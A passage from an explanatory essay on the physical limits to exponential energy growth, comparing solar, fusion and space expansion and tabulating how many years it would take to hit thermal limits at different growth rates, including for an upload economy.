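### Sun, fusion and space

Solar power adds little heat, because most of the sunlight that panels catch would have warmed the earth anyway, but the available area limits how much it can supply. Panels that covered a tenth of all land and converted 20 percent of the light would supply about 700 terawatts, roughly forty times today's energy use. Fusion would need far less land and its fuel is plentiful, but all the energy it released would add heat to the earth. Neither source would allow energy use on earth to grow forever.

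Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from the earth, although goods used on earth would still release heat here. Uploads could move to space more easily than people because they need no air or food. In orbit near the earth, a 10-kilowatt upload would need about 25 square metres of solar panels and, since no air or water would carry heat away, 11 square metres of radiator. The main obstacle is launching this equipment, or building factories that could make it from asteroids or the moon.

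Expanding into space would only postpone the end of exponential growth in energy use. At 2.3 percent growth a year, energy use would equal the sun's output in about 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect the energy in time.

How soon each limit matters depends heavily on the growth rate. Power grids, electrical transformers and chip supplies already constrain AI. The other limits are centuries away at Murphy's rate, but much closer if abundance brings explosive growth and energy use grows with it.

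| Limit | Doublings from today | At 2.3 percent a year | At 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat matches today's global warming imbalance, about 1 watt per square metre | 5 | 150 years | 13 years |
| Solar panels cover a tenth of all land | 5.3 | 160 years | 14 years |
| Waste heat equals the sunlight the earth absorbs | 12.7 | 380 years | 34 years |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 44 | 1,300 years | 117 years |

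Hanson imagined an economy of uploads that doubled roughly every month. If energy use doubled at that pace, it would reach the third limit in about a year. An economy could keep growing that fast only if it needed far less energy per unit of output or did most of its work away from the earth.
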